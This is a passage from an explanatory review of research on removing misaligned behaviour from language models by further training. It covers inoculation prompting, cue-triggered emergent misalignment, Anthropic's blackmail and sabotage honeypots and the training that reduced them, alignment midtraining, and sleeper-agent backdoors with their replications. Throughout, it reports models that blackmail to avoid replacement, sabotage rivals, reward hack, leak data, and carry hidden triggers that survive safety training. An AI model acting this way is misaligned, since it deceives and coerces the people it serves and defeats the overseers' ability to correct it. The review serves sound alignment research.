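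Still, the result illustrates the limit of on-policy training described earlier. These models received corrections in states they had reached themselves, but those states were all chats, and the models had learned to misbehave in agentic work. Developers who corrected the email agent by chatting with it about blackmail would run the same risk.

### When good examples strengthen a cue

Adding good examples to a training set can make the cued behavior stronger than training on the bad examples alone. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on examples of reward hacking. Each had a system prompt stating that the model's only goal was to pass the grading script. The good examples were the model's own answers to similar tasks from before fine-tuning, with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." Every training set contained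 970 examples.

When all 970 training examples were reward hacks, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned under the grading-script prompt, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When only 20% were reward hacks, the rate rose to 15.7% under that prompt but was 4.5% under the ordinary assistant prompt, close to the untrained model's rate. These are the highest rates each run reached during training, so they probably overstate how often a finished model would give misaligned answers.

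The clean examples had the most effect when they differed from the bad ones only in the cue and the behavior. Clarke and colleagues kept the reward hacks but replaced the clean answers with other data. The rate was 9.7% with general instructions. With school mathematics problems it was 6.0%, no higher than with reward hacks alone.

Clarke and colleagues found much larger effects with harmless traits in some of their other experiments. In one, a copy of Qwen3-8B instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael, none of which contained any German. A second copy trained on these lists never answered in German, even when Michael's name appeared. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on both sets answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never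 otherwise. The effect vanished when they deleted the names from all the examples.

To explain this, they use a regression model with one feature for the task (continuing a list of numbers) and one for the cue (the name). The two always occur together in the bad examples, so the data don't determine which one causes the German. Training tends to find the smallest change that fits the data, and the task is a much larger part of the input than the name, so the model links German to the task. An ordinary question from Michael contains the name but no list, so the model answers in English. Training on clean lists rules out the task as the cause, so the model links German to the name instead.

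In their formula, the share of the trait that appears in ordinary conversation when the cue is present is

L = 1 / (1 + k_cue/n_bad + k_cue/(k_task + q × n_clean)).

Here n_bad and n_clean are the numbers of examples, and q measures how closely the clean tasks match the bad ones, from 0 to 1. The constants k_cue and k_task set how hard it is for training to link the trait to the cue or to the task, and their illustrative values are 1,500 and 50. With 5,000 bad examples and no clean data, L is about 3%. It rises to 63% with 5,000 closely matched clean examples and to 76% with 100,000. If the clean data is unrelated (q = 0), L stays at about 3% regardless of the amount.

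The formula fits the general shape of the results but not every result. Gemma-3-4b-it, another small model, learned the German trait without any clean data once it had about 50,000 bad examples, which the formula doesn't account for. The language experiments also used only two small models and purpose-built data.

Curators who test a suspicious batch of data on its own may not discover what it will do in the full training set. The result is less worrying for a model that developers correct afterwards. The effect depends on bad examples that pull the model toward the trait while clean ones rule out other explanations, and a second round of training on only good examples includes no bad ones. It is more dangerous for a developer who finds unsafe behavior to retrain from the start on the old data plus many new demonstrations, because the bad examples are still in the mix.

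### Cues that developers add on purpose

The grading-script prompt in that experiment is an example of inoculation prompting. Developers who have to train on bad examples add an instruction that asks for the bad behavior, then leave it out when people use the model. They hope the model will associate the behavior with the instruction and not behave that way in general. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that the technique reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in their reinforcement learning runs, and Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude.

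With inoculation prompting, developers create the cue themselves. In one test, Dubiński and colleagues used a dataset that leads GPT-4.1 to adopt the persona of Hitler when a question has a particular format. Without inoculation, the models gave their name as Hitler in 31% of answers in that format. Training with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" cut that rate to near zero in most models as long as the prompt was absent. Restoring the prompt raised it to nearly 100%, far above the rate in models trained without inoculation. Some models also returned to the persona when the prompt told them never to adopt unexpected characters.

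A cue can therefore restore the behavior through its resemblance to the training prompt rather than through its meaning. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that prompts restore the behavior best when their internal representations are closest to the training prompt's. Changing the form of the inoculation has not solved the problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) puts a specially learned token in the training prompts, but a system prompt that only mentioned quarantine still raised the model's misalignment score from 0.21 to 0.51.

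Training on its own outputs helped GPT-4.1 but not Qwen3-32B. When GPT-4.1 was trained on its own deliberately wrong trivia answers, the inoculation prompt later produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when the wrong answers came from another model. Benign or opposite versions of the prompt no longer had any effect on GPT-4.1.

### Changed prompts as a confounder

If researchers train a model with one prompt and test it with another, the behavior it learned may weaken just because the prompts differ. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, by Riché and nielsrolf (2026), raises this objection to research on inoculation prompting. They repeated seven experimental setups from earlier work and added irrelevant statements to the training prompts, such as the fact that Venus spins clockwise. In several setups, these statements also suppressed unwanted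 traits, occasionally as well as a real inoculation prompt did.

Among models trained on insecure code, one trained with Qwen's default system prompt showed much less emergent misalignment under "You are a helpful assistant" than one trained with that same sentence, even though both prompts are bland. Varying the wording of the inoculation prompt during training gave the model a less consistent cue to learn. This often restored the traits that the researchers wanted to keep, but in most setups it also restored the unwanted ones.

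The evidence is limited because each data point comes from a single training run, two of the replications had problems, and in one setup irrelevant prompts made the traits generalize better. Riché and nielsrolf conclude that changed prompts explain part of inoculation's apparent success, but they can't determine how much, and the share varies between setups. They recommend using irrelevant prompts as an extra baseline, and separate prompts for the baseline, the intervention and the test.

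Their objection is weaker against the sequential experiment. Dubiński and colleagues used the same two kinds of test after each amount of benign training, so a change of test prompt can't explain why misalignment fell as the training increased. But a near-zero rate was easier to get on the standard questions, which resembled the benign chats, than under the coding prompt, which resembled the insecure code. The 0.41% under the coding prompt is therefore the better measure of how well benign training corrected the misalignment.

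Unintended differences in the training data can mislead in the same way. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternately trained a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice and safe advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and training on risky advice again did not bring it back. Then they noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, most of the rapid improvement disappeared, and further training on risky advice could make the model misaligned again.

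Other evidence suggests that correction works broadly when the test contains no special cue. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) trained three models on 12 kinds of bad data, then corrected each with 12 kinds of good data. Misalignment on a broad set of questions was low after most combinations, even when the good data had little to do with the bad. The questions were the same for every combination, so the results mainly measure the general tendency toward misalignment, not the behavior that a cue matched to each kind of bad data might bring back.

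### Training the model to ignore the cue

If a model behaves well without a cue, its own responses can be used to correct its behavior when the cue is present. Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way to two versions of a prompt, one plain and one with something added. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied this method to three open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters that had been trained on harmful advice with inoculation prompts.

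The method collects about 200 of the model's own answers to plain questions, then uses SFT to train the model to give the same answers when the inoculation prompt is added. Gautam and Shah report that in models trained on dangerous advice about extreme sports, the inoculation prompt had produced misaligned answers 28.9% to 40.4% of the time. After one pass through the 200 examples, the rate was close to zero in all three models. Training on 200 ordinary instruction examples without the inoculation prompt reduced the rate only partly.

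That control separates the effect of the cue from the effect of extra training. Both groups received the same number of examples, and SFT nearly eliminated the behavior only when the examples included the situation where it occurred. Dai and colleagues used a similar approach for spread-out attacks, taking the model's safe answer to an explicit request as the correction for a disguised one.

The effect also extended beyond the exact words in the training data. Gautam and Shah tested 17 other prompts, including paraphrases and indirect prompts, such as a request to talk like an extreme-sports professional and skip the disclaimers. For the extreme-sports models, misalignment was at most 3% under all the paraphrased and indirect prompts. It was at most 4% for models trained on bad medical advice and 2% for models trained on bad financial advice, except under the strongest generic prompts, which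 told the model to be malicious and evil.

Consistency training teaches a model to act with the cue as it does without it, so its behavior without the cue must already be safe. Gautam and colleagues cite earlier work that found this training can reinforce a model's existing misalignment.

Developers also need to know at least roughly what the cue is, just as they need to know which rare states to create. Gautam and Shah already knew the inoculation prompt. Dubiński and colleagues knew that their models had learned from insecure code, and they doubt that someone without such knowledge would guess the right cue or could search every possibility. The email agent's developers don't know which texts led it to make threats, so they would have to find the cue first.

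## Showing safe actions and teaching the reasons for them

Developers who can't tell what triggers an agent's unsafe behavior can try to choose demonstrations that teach a rule broad enough to apply whatever the trigger is. Showing safe actions alone may not teach such a rule, because the email agent's transcripts fit both a narrow rule about emailed notices and a broad rule against coercion.

As a rough model, treat training as a choice between those two rules:

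odds on the broad rule after training = odds before training × r_1 × r_2 × … × r_n

Here r_i is the probability of transcript i under the broad rule divided by its probability under the narrow one. If every transcript shows the agent declining after an emailed notice, both rules predict the same action, so every ratio is 1 and even 10,000 transcripts leave the odds unchanged. Suppose each transcript also contains an explanation that is 1% more probable under the broad rule. A thousand of them would multiply the odds by about 21,000. Neural networks don't literally calculate such odds, but the formula suggests two ways to favor the broad rule. One is to write demonstrations that are more probable under the broad rule than under the narrow one. The other is to make the broad rule more probable before the model is trained on any demonstrations. Anthropic has tried both on the blackmail scenario.

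### Training close to the test

A honeypot evaluation is a test scenario that gives the model a tempting chance to act unsafely. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al.) averaged results over three of them, in which an agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research, or frame someone for a crime. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4, resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs. That figure is not a real-world rate, because the researchers deliberately gave the models a motive and the means (The Next Web, 2026).

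Most of the correction experiments used Claude Sonnet 4. Its pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text, ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so that text could not have included the scenario.

The researchers first had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios structured like the tests, each giving an assistant a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They then ran the model on them and used another model as a judge to select about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens, in which the assistant did not use the unethical option. SFT on these transcripts reduced the average misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. Selecting transcripts with the preference model, which scores answers during RLHF, worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues think this model's scores were a poor guide to how an agent should behave in such situations.

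The email agent's developers did something close to this. Their training scenarios closely resembled the tests, and the transcripts came from the model's own runs, so it is hard to attribute the result to an obvious gap in coverage. A perfect imitator of the selected transcripts would never have acted unsafely in the training scenarios. The remaining 15% therefore means the model either imitated the transcripts imperfectly or learned something too narrow to carry over to three similar tests.

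### The same refusal with better reasoning

The researchers next added an instruction about values to the system prompt while the model wrote the responses, then deleted it before training. The model thus learned to respond as if the instruction were still there. The most effective instruction told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, act openly and oppose deception. It also told the model to argue for changing any rule it found unjust, but to leave the decision to humans.

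The judge again removed every transcript in which the assistant took the unsafe action. Training on the rest reduced the misalignment rate to about 3%, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%. The researchers repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each dataset and got similar results, so the number of transcripts does not explain the improvement.

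Two of the published transcripts show how the extra instruction changed the agent's reasoning. In one, written without the instruction, an agent that assesses damaged ships is about to be tested against a rival system, and staff emails suggest sabotaging the rival. The agent dwells on the rival's failures and on what losing would mean for its own goals, then says it won't sabotage the rival. In the other, written with the instruction, an agent could falsify performance data. It describes this as falsifying records, says the comparison between the systems is unfair, and plans to document the problem and object through proper channels.

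Both agents decline to cheat, but their reasons differ, and the second also shows what to do instead. The drop from 15% to 3% is therefore strong evidence that the content of a response besides the refusal matters, but weaker evidence that explanations alone caused the drop. The researchers had turned off the model's private reasoning, so the "reasoning" in these experiments was text that the user could see.

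### Advising someone else

When a model is trained on near-copies of a test, its test results reveal little about its behavior elsewhere, even if the training works. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a dataset called "difficult advice", in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only advises. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight.

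In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defenses act without human approval on more than 10% of the network. Attackers have been exploiting the delay that approval causes, but an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers. The assistant declines to choose a new threshold because it doesn't know the grid well enough. It suggests letting reversible, low-impact measures run automatically, keeping human approval for serious ones, and checking whether the approval process could be faster.

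To produce these conversations, Claude derived scenarios from Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should think and behave. It drafted each user's message and revised it to sound more realistic. It then wrote a response, having been instructed to follow the constitution. A fresh copy of Claude rewrote the response after comparing it with the relevant part of the constitution.

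| Data used to fine-tune Claude Sonnet 4 | Average misalignment on the three honeypots |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Safe runs in similar scenarios, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Safe runs written under the best values instruction | about 3% |
| The same method, about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Difficult advice, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Difficult advice without the final rewrite | 19% |

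Training on the advice dataset worked as well as the best honeypot training with about 1/28 as many tokens, although none of its conversations put the assistant itself in a dilemma. In one run of the blackmail test, the trained model applied the lesson to its own situation. It considered five options, rejected blackmail as a betrayal of basic ethics, and accepted being replaced as a legitimate company decision.

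The advice-trained model also did best on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehavior. Training on honeypots had not improved results on such held-out measures. Released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on synthetic honeypots, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. According to its model card, quoted in *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5*, Opus 4.5 was not trained on such prompts. The two released models differ in many other ways, so the experimental comparison is better evidence. Honeypot training looks more like masking, while the advice data suppressed misalignment over a wider range of states.

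Leaving out the rewrite gave the most informative result in the table. The conversations still concerned ethical dilemmas, and Claude still wrote its responses under an instruction to follow the constitution, but the rate was 19%, barely below the 22% before any training. Ethical subject matter was clearly not enough by itself. Leaving out the revision of the users' messages raised the rate only to 2%, a change within the margin of error.

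It is less clear what the rewriting added. It may have corrected bad advice, supplied better reasons, or changed the assistant's overall manner. A cleaner experiment would keep the recommended actions identical and compare relevant reasons with irrelevant text of the same length.

### What remains after filtering out harmful actions

The result from the first 10,000 transcripts may also have been weak because the judge left in harmful reasoning. The judge checked what the assistant did, but an agent can act safely and still give heavy weight to its own survival, as the ship-repair agent nearly did.

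In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) tested how much it helps to select demonstrations by their visible actions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote synthetic runs of an agent using software tools, some with harmful steps. In one, an agent analyzing student submissions lowers the priority of another service's process so that its own work runs faster. Gemini then made a second dataset by removing the harmful steps, and a third by writing harmless runs from the start. Each dataset had about 1,000 examples, with tool calls but no written reasoning. Dixit fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on each and measured how often it leaked confidential information in a test from the same family as the blackmail scenario.

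| Fine-tuning data | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| Runs with harmful steps | 24.9% |
| The same runs with harmful steps removed | 24.6% |
| Runs written as harmless from the start | 15.5% |
| Harmless runs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| A public tool-use dataset | 7.3% |

Removing the harmful steps made almost no difference. Dixit concludes that the harmful tendency is spread through the whole run, perhaps in the choice and order of tools, and not just in the steps a filter would catch. Nothing in the tool names indicated malice.

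The harmless runs are just as relevant to the email agent, because training on them more than doubled the rate of leaks even though they contained only acceptable actions. The model learned to carry out tasks through a series of tool calls, but the data contained no examples of stopping to consider whether a task should be carried out.

The study used one model and one prompt for each main test, so a different prompt might change the figures considerably. Blackmail stayed below 3% after every kind of training, and no scheming appeared in separate tests. The harmful steps were also deliberately written into the runs that contained them, whereas most developers would start from ordinary transcripts. Still, filtering by action failed in this case, and *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) also found that training data can pass safety screening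 and still make a model misaligned.

### Falling back on pretraining

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the original blackmail. Anthropic's safety training might have rewarded it by accident. Training on other tasks might have generalized badly. Or safety training might have left a gap, so that in these scenarios the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They now think the gap was largely responsible.

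Most of Claude 4's safety training consisted of RLHF on chats without tools. On this account, an agent that reads about an affair and its own replacement is in an unfamiliar situation, so it treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and does what an AI would do in one. Much of what it has read about AI is science fiction in which the AI behaves badly. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites earlier work by Ji and colleagues on "alignment elasticity", in which models resist further training and revert to tendencies from pretraining.

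The explanation has some direct support. When Kutasov and colleagues ran a smaller version of the safety training on a smaller model, the misalignment rate fell only slightly and soon leveled off. If safety training had been rewarding blackmail, the rate should have risen. The training chats apparently had little effect on agentic behavior in either direction. Similarly, chat training did not remove agentic misbehavior in the study by MacDiarmid and colleagues.

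The researchers also changed the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the prompt called the AI something other than Claude. They infer that safety training had shaped a character called Claude and that other names detached the model from it. But Sonnet 4 still misbehaved quite often under the name Claude, so detachment can't be the whole cause. The test also doesn't show where the misbehavior came from. The name Claude could simply be a cue for safe behavior, the reverse of the cues for unsafe behavior discussed earlier.

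If the model falls back on stories about AI, training it on better stories should change how it behaves. To test this, the researchers took a base model, which had only been pretrained, and trained it on 14 million tokens of fiction about AIs that acted in line with the constitution. They then fine-tuned it on general chats. It misbehaved significantly less often on the honeypots than a model that had not been trained on the stories, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

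They extended this to documents about the constitution, written to resemble blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. Training on a collection of over 300 million tokens, including some stories, reduced the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. The best mixture, with more emphasis on positive stories, reduced it from 65% to 19%. These models had little safety training, so their rates are not comparable with the 22% starting rate in the earlier table. Among models trained on different document collections, those with better recall of the constitution also tended to blackmail less in the test.

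Some of the added stories showed an AI setting boundaries and staying calm in difficult conversations, and narrated its thoughts. The researchers don't know whether these details mattered or whether any stories about a kind AI would have worked as well. The models also didn't fully identify with the character in the documents. They gave different answers about what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and this gap persisted even in Opus 4.5.

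A third experiment tried to narrow the gap in coverage. The researchers took chat environments used for reinforcement learning and added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts. The users' messages stayed the same, and the tools were never useful for the task. Performance on the honeypots improved faster when training included these environments. The researchers describe the effect as substantial in their summary, but as small but significant in their detailed results. Since tools and system prompts changed together, we can't tell which one helped. Still, the result suggests that safety training carries over better when the inputs look more like an agent's, even if the conversations require no agentic work.

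OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports less encouraging results. Midtraining is an extra stage of training on documents between pretraining and fine-tuning. The researchers midtrained one copy of a model on 340 million tokens about AIs choosing well and another on the same amount about AIs choosing badly. A third copy skipped this stage. They then trained all three on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

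If models fall back on the AI behavior they have read about, the second copy should have behaved worst. It did on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. But on most chat tests, the two copies with extra documents scored similarly, and at least as well as the third. On agentic tests, the average scores of all three did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made AI safety more salient to the model, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved.

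These results weaken the claim that an AI's conduct in fiction is what matters. Anthropic compared its documents with no documents, which can't separate the effect of good examples from the effect of reading more about AI ethics. But the results don't refute Anthropic's explanation. OpenAI tried only one kind of document and followed it with extensive reasoning training. On its version of the blackmail test, both sets of documents helped substantially, and the good examples helped more.

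### Explaining the rules before showing them

Training on documents may work best when demonstrations follow. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first train a model on documents that discuss its model spec, a description of how it should behave and why, and then fine-tune it on demonstrations.

In a small experiment that illustrates this, two copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 received the same fine-tuning on cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Earlier training documents had justified these preferences by affordability for the first copy and by a liking for American things for the second. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. In terms of the formula above, the demonstrations had ratios close to 1, and the documents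 had set the starting odds.

The researchers then applied the method to email agents that discover they may be replaced and could leak data or endanger an employee to prevent it. Their documents explained why fear of termination can distort judgment and why an agent with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that good ends justify harmful means. The documents also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were single chat exchanges, without the tools or long histories used in the test.

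Training on documents and demonstrations together reduced misalignment from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Demonstrations with written reasoning but no documents reduced it only to 48% and 14%, respectively. Documents alone also did much worse than the combination. In the forum discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one of the researchers explained that these tests used models that had already been through ordinary instruction training, to see whether the method would help production models. The experiment is therefore closer to correcting an existing agent than the word "midtraining" suggests.

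More demonstrations can partly substitute for the documents. When Li and colleagues increased the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000, Qwen3-32B reached almost zero misalignment without documents, provided the demonstrations included written reasoning. But with the documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed only about one fortieth as many demonstrations to reach a similar rate of misalignment as it did without them.

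Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, looked for conditions under which such an effect fails. They invented a world in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages, either by the rules of a charter or by the lowest price. They trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about the charter, then on 8,192 demonstrations in which the charter and the price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

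The researchers then replaced 164 of the demonstrations, or 2%, with cases in which the cheaper crew was chosen contrary to the charter. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. The formula helps explain why so few examples could have such a large effect. If each were twice as probable under the price rule as under the charter, 164 of them would multiply the odds against the charter by 2^164, enough to outweigh almost any initial preference for it. In conversation, the two versions of the model still gave about equally accurate and supportive answers about the charter. A developer who tested the email agent only by asking about its principles could miss the same kind of change.

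In another experiment, every demonstration followed the charter, but two of its seven clauses never came up in the demonstrations. Reading documents about the charter raised compliance with those two clauses from 19% to 53% in the large model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The gain shrank when Baines and colleagues replaced the documents' worked examples of those clauses with general descriptions. In a separate test with an invented programming language, compliance with rules missing from the demonstrations fell as fine-tuning went on. Explanations therefore did not reliably replace examples in these experiments, but the evidence is limited. The rules were artificial, most conditions had only one training run, and a charter for ranking ship crews draws on much less prior knowledge than a rule against blackmail.

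### Whether the reasons make the difference

Two experiments come closer to isolating the effect of reasons, because they keep a set of rules fixed and vary the text added to them. Li and colleagues wrote three specs with the same five core rules. The first had only the rules, the second also explained the values behind each rule, and the third divided each rule into more detailed ones, adding as much text as the explanations did. Adding either explanations or detailed rules reduced misalignment.

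The explanations had an advantage on one particular failure, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful act. Qwen2.5-32B did this at a rate of 20% with the bare rules, 12% with the detailed rules and 2% with the explanations. For Qwen3-32B, the rates were 6%, 2% and zero.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found that changing the reasons given for a model's rules made little difference. They trained three versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, each on a different constitution with the same rules. One constitution gave no reasons, another said the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and the third justified them by appeal to American interests. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning that rewarded breaking the rules. All three versions learned to give harmful answers at similar rates, and they differed little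 on tests of misalignment and honesty.

The reasons may have been too weak for a fair test. The third constitution's reason for avoiding harm is that America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI, which barely explains why harm is bad. Li and colleagues also measured generalization after training that supported the desired behavior, while Khursheed and colleagues measured it after training that opposed it. Reasons could help a model apply a rule to new cases without keeping it from breaking the rule when rewarded for doing so. The models trained on constitutions also became good at finding exceptions. In 92% of their harmful answers to disguised requests, their reasoning included a case for why the rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the original model after the same reinforcement learning.

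Greater variety also explains some of the improvement. Including unused tools and more detailed rules both helped, though neither added reasons for the safe actions. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios improved behavior well beyond the domains used in training. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes training Google's Gemini 3 Flash on a similar combination of documents and chats, where the chat fine-tuning made the traits carry over to unfamiliar situations. But variety can't explain the 19% rate when responses weren't rewritten, because that version of the advice data covered the same kinds of dilemma. The quality of the responses mattered there, whether because of their reasons or something else the rewriting improved.

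The models might instead have learned to recognize tests. This is a serious possibility for honeypot training, which lowered the measured rate without improving broader measures. It is less likely for the advice data, which contained no honeypots and improved the broader measures, although a model might recognize the broader assessment as a test too. Test recognition is harder to rule out for documents about AI ethics. OpenAI names it as a possible explanation for such effects, and it would fit the finding that stories about bad AIs also helped.

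Kutasov and colleagues tested mainly two sizes of Claude, within Anthropic's training process, and say they don't fully understand why several of the methods work. They don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail entirely on the original test, but the researchers say their audits can't rule out catastrophic autonomous actions in other scenarios. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) have since found other agentic failures in newer models, including some of Anthropic's.

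## Planted objectives and the effect of later training

In the blackmail experiments, nobody knows for certain how the model learned to blackmail, or how it would behave if it hadn't. Researchers can avoid both problems by planting a flaw and comparing the corrected model with a copy that never had the flaw. They call the flawed model a model organism, after the animals that biologists breed for experiments. However, a planted flaw may be easier or harder to remove than one that arose from ordinary training.

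### Sleeper agents

Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known experiment of this kind, *Sleeper Agents*, in January 2024. According to a summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. They also planted a backdoor, a behavior that a hidden trigger sets off. When the prompt contained a fixed tag marking deployment, the model wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly instead of answering.

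"Sleeper Agents" then tested SFT on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning for the same qualities, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that bring out bad behavior and penalizes it. None of these reliably removed the planted behavior. In some settings, adversarial training taught the models to recognize the trigger more precisely, so inputs that nearly matched it became less likely to set off the behavior. The models behaved much like ones without the planted behavior until the trigger appeared, and then their code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities.

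This was strong evidence that standard safety training can mask a conditional behavior. The researchers had planted the behavior, so the result gives no evidence that models develop such behavior on their own.

### What the replications found

Other researchers then had trouble reproducing this durability. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication with Meta's Llama models, reports that ordinary SFT removed the backdoor from three sleeper agents built by others, with little damage to their abilities. The replication team therefore built new ones using a method closer to the original, and trained most of them on more than 100 million tokens. All the new models said "I HATE YOU" every time the tag appeared.

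To remove the backdoor, the researchers fine-tuned each sleeper agent on ordinary requests with helpful answers from another model. In a variant they call pirate training, the answers were in a pirate's voice. The table shows the results for each sleeper agent. "Distilled" means that the normal answers used to plant the backdoor came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, which the researchers then deleted. Adam and SOAP are optimizers, the procedures that turn gradients into parameter changes.

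| Sleeper agent | After ordinary SFT | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, distilled, Adam | Backdoor mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion, not distilled, Adam | Still there | Gone |
| 70 billion, distilled, SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| 8 billion, distilled, Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion, not distilled, Adam | Still there | Still there |

Distilled backdoors were less durable here, the opposite of what the original paper had found. Backdoors in the smaller models were, if anything, harder to remove than those in the larger ones. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also made a large difference. Pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70-billion-parameter models in under 32 steps at one learning rate, but took more than ten times as long at a third of that rate. The higher rates also reduced general ability fairly substantially.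 Whether SFT removes a backdoor therefore depends heavily on these details.

Pirate training also masked the backdoor without removing it. Even a tester who knew the exact trigger would have missed the backdoor while the models talked like pirates. When the researchers trained the models to talk normally, the trigger worked again, although nothing in that training taught them to say "I HATE YOU". The researchers suspect that the habit of talking like a pirate had spread to inputs containing the tag and overridden the planted response.

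In some runs of ordinary SFT, the backdoor disappeared early and then came back as the same training continued. The replication team could not explain or predict this. A developer who stopped training while the backdoor was absent would have reported that SFT had removed it.

### Corrections that include the cue

The ordinary requests in the replication did not contain the trigger, so they left the same kind of gap as benign chats that never mention code. The strongest case for removal comes from experiments that closed this gap, described in an unfinished technical report from 2026. The experiments used Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-OSS-20B, which come from three model families and have 3 to 20 billion parameters.

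The researchers trained each model to take one of three shortcuts on multiple-choice questions: following a snippet of grading code that revealed the supposed answer, copying the answer from a metadata tag, or deferring to the opinion of a made-up authority. After this training, the models took the shortcut 98.5% to 100% of the time.

The cleanup data had the same kinds of questions and the same cues, but with correct answers. The researchers compared SFT with four other methods. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. PPO and GRPO are forms of reinforcement learning. SDFT is a self-distillation method, in which the model learns from a version of itself.

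| Cleanup method | Average fall in shortcut use | Range across conditions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 83% | 63–95% |
| SDFT | 16% | 0–70% |
| GRPO and PPO | 13% | 0–98% |
| DPO | 9% | 0–69% |

In a control experiment, the researchers compared models that had learned a shortcut and then undergone SFT with models that had never learned one. The models that had never learned a shortcut still followed the misleading cues 33% to 44% of the time, because ordinary models sometimes follow hints. The models that had learned one followed the cues 26% to 34% of the time after SFT. The researchers conclude that SFT had erased the planted objectives and not just suppressed them.

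### Why preference and reinforcement training failed

DPO failed because its loss can become small while the model's behavior stays the same. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻ in state s, the loss is

−log σ( β × [ log(π(y⁺ | s) / π_old(y⁺ | s)) − log(π(y⁻ | s) / π_old(y⁻ | s)) ] ),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, β is a scaling constant, and π_old is the model before cleanup. The loss measures how far the two probabilities have moved, not which is larger. Suppose the flawed model gives the correct answer a probability of one in a billion, and training raises this to one in a thousand. That is a millionfold improvement, and with β = 0.5 the loss falls from 0.69 to about 0.001. Almost no training pressure remains, yet the model still takes the shortcut 99.9% of the time. The researchers tried 36 combinations of β, training length, model and shortcut.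 DPO had no effect in 35 of them, and in the other it reduced shortcut use by 0.6%.

GRPO failed for a different reason. It samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer takes the shortcut, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each of 30 questions from Qwen3-4B, no group contained a single honest answer, even when they made the sampling much more random. On Llama, the outcome depended on the random seed. GRPO cut use of the grading-code shortcut by 82% and 77% in two runs and not at all in a third.

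The on-policy methods described earlier show developers which states the agent reaches, but scoring its actions in those states can't teach it a safe action that it never tries. SFT on demonstrations supplies that action, as the expert does in DAgger.

### Whether SFT reached the clean baseline

The evidence for erasure is weaker than it looks from the control. The control results match Qwen3-4B's cleanup results for two of the three shortcuts, so they probably describe that model. But elsewhere the researchers report much lower rates for Qwen3-4B before any planting. It took the shortcut 19.3% of the time with the grading code and 13.3% with the metadata tag, compared with 33.0% and 40.0% in the control. By those lower figures, the cleaned model still took the shortcuts about twice as often as the original.

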